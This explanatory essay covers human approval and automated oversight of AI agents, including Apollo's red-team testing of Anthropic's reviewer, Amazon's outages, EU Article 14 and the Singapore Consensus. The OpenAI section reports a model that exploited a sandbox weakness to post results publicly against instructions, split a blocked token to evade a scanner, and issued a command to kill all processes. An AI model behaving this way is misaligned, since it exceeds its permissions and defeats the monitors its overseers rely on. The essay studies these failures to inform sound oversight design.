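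Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer in a way that other deployers could copy. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Retesting only the attacks the old version had missed would not have revealed these new failures.

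The announcement gives no error rate at which Anthropic would make manual approval the default again. A single session returns to approval prompts after the reviewer repeatedly blocks actions, but harmful actions that the reviewer allows don't count towards that limit. Anthropic would have to find those through audits or incidents.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon reportedly moved toward more human approval after a series of outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes four high-severity incidents on the company's retail website in a single week, including one in March that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, wrote in an email that AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would need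 sign-off from more senior engineers. According to internal documents that CNBC obtained, Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon denies the reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

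Both accounts could be partly right. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. If these requirements applied to every change, with or without AI, Amazon could have tightened approval without a rule specifically for AI users. The public evidence doesn't show whether the senior sign-off rule ever took effect.

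A senior engineer might have caught the bad advice, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Limiting how far one mistake can spread would help even when a reviewer misses the mistake. Basing review requirements on how important the system is also avoids having to decide what counts as "AI-assisted", which is difficult when engineers use AI for most of their work.

The 90-day limit gives managers a date to decide whether the extra reviews are still worthwhile, but the passing of 90 days is weak evidence that the reviews can stop. By the same 3/n rule, even 90 days without an outage would be consistent with a rate of about one outage a month.

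### OpenAI's pause and return

The model that kept testing its sandbox was in limited, monitored use inside OpenAI. In one case, it was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's work chat. The benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then opened a public pull request on GitHub.

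In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. A person approving one step at a time might have accepted each one. OpenAI concludes that a safeguard also has to consider what a whole sequence of actions is working towards.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it. After a pause, the user inspects the work and decides whether the model may continue. This restores human approval when the monitor detects a problem, without requiring it before every action.

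To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated every action they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a shared machine, which did no damage because it timed out. A team that judges severity by what an action could have done would probably rate that command as more severe. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so when the safeguards caught nothing, it could mean that there was nothing to catch.

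By 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had not observed any serious circumvention. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions this covers, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate. Still, OpenAI made the changes in a sensible order. It kept access limited and started with a monitor that interrupted too often, then reduced the unnecessary interruptions.

### Article 14 and the Singapore Consensus

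Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

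These rules generally don't require a person to approve each action. But for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a software team's branches would normally fall outside both groups.

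The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an AI safety research agenda with no legal force, written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, government institutes and universities. Its companion report on agents acknowledges, in a principle on human oversight, that people can't approve every action in a long task. The principle calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Approval prompts are one option, alongside live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

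Under the principle, deployers can also relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, instead of granting it autonomy by default. Developers should base these decisions on performance data, but the principle doesn't specify how much is enough. A failure bound can set that threshold. Claude Code's change fits the principle only partly. Anthropic collected performance data, but a new user gets auto mode from the first session, before the agent has any record on that user's work.

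### Whether law should require particular approval steps

One argument for requiring approval by law is that deployers don't count losses to other people when they decide what to review. Suppose each claim that an insurer's agent wrongly rejects costs the insurer $50 and the customer $5,000. If a $2 review catches 90% of these mistakes, reviewing every rejection saves the insurer money only when more than 4.4% of rejections are wrong. Including the customer's loss lowers that threshold to about 0.04%. A legal requirement could make the insurer review rejections that it would otherwise let through.

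A legal requirement for approval could also settle who is responsible for an agent's mistake. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit and colleagues, 2023) discusses an agent that makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have refused to let the agent buy anything, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Each can blame the others, and the one held responsible may have had no reasonable way to prevent the mistake. If the law required a specific one of them to obtain approval, an investigator could check whether they did.

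Developers do not have to reduce human approval as models become more capable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. On that view, legislators can reasonably restrict which level developers choose, especially for decisions that need someone's consent.

Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular forms of human involvement. In its February data, experienced users approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more often. It concludes that requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making them safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when needed.

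The testers' low catch rate supports Anthropic's doubts about approval prompts. But Anthropic's argument is strongest against requiring approval for everything, which Article 14 doesn't do, and weaker against requiring it for a few kinds of decision. Its data on experienced users also comes from programming, and unlike a programmer, a customer whose insurance claim has been rejected can't interrupt the agent. Anthropic also has a financial interest, because it sells agents that mandatory approval would slow down.

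Another objection is that a required approver may have little real control. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column reprinted from the Financial Times, notes that AI can produce decisions faster than people can assess them, and that people tend to trust machines even after a warning. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, cited in the column, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when the whole system fails.

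This is a good reason to regulate how well reviewers check decisions, as well as whether their approval is required. A regulator could limit the duty to decisions that affect other people's money, rights or safety. It could then require the deployer to show, with seeded tests and not just an approval log, that its reviewers catch a set share of bad decisions at their normal workload. An insurer whose reviewers caught 14% would have to give them more time, use a better check or stop the agent from rejecting claims.
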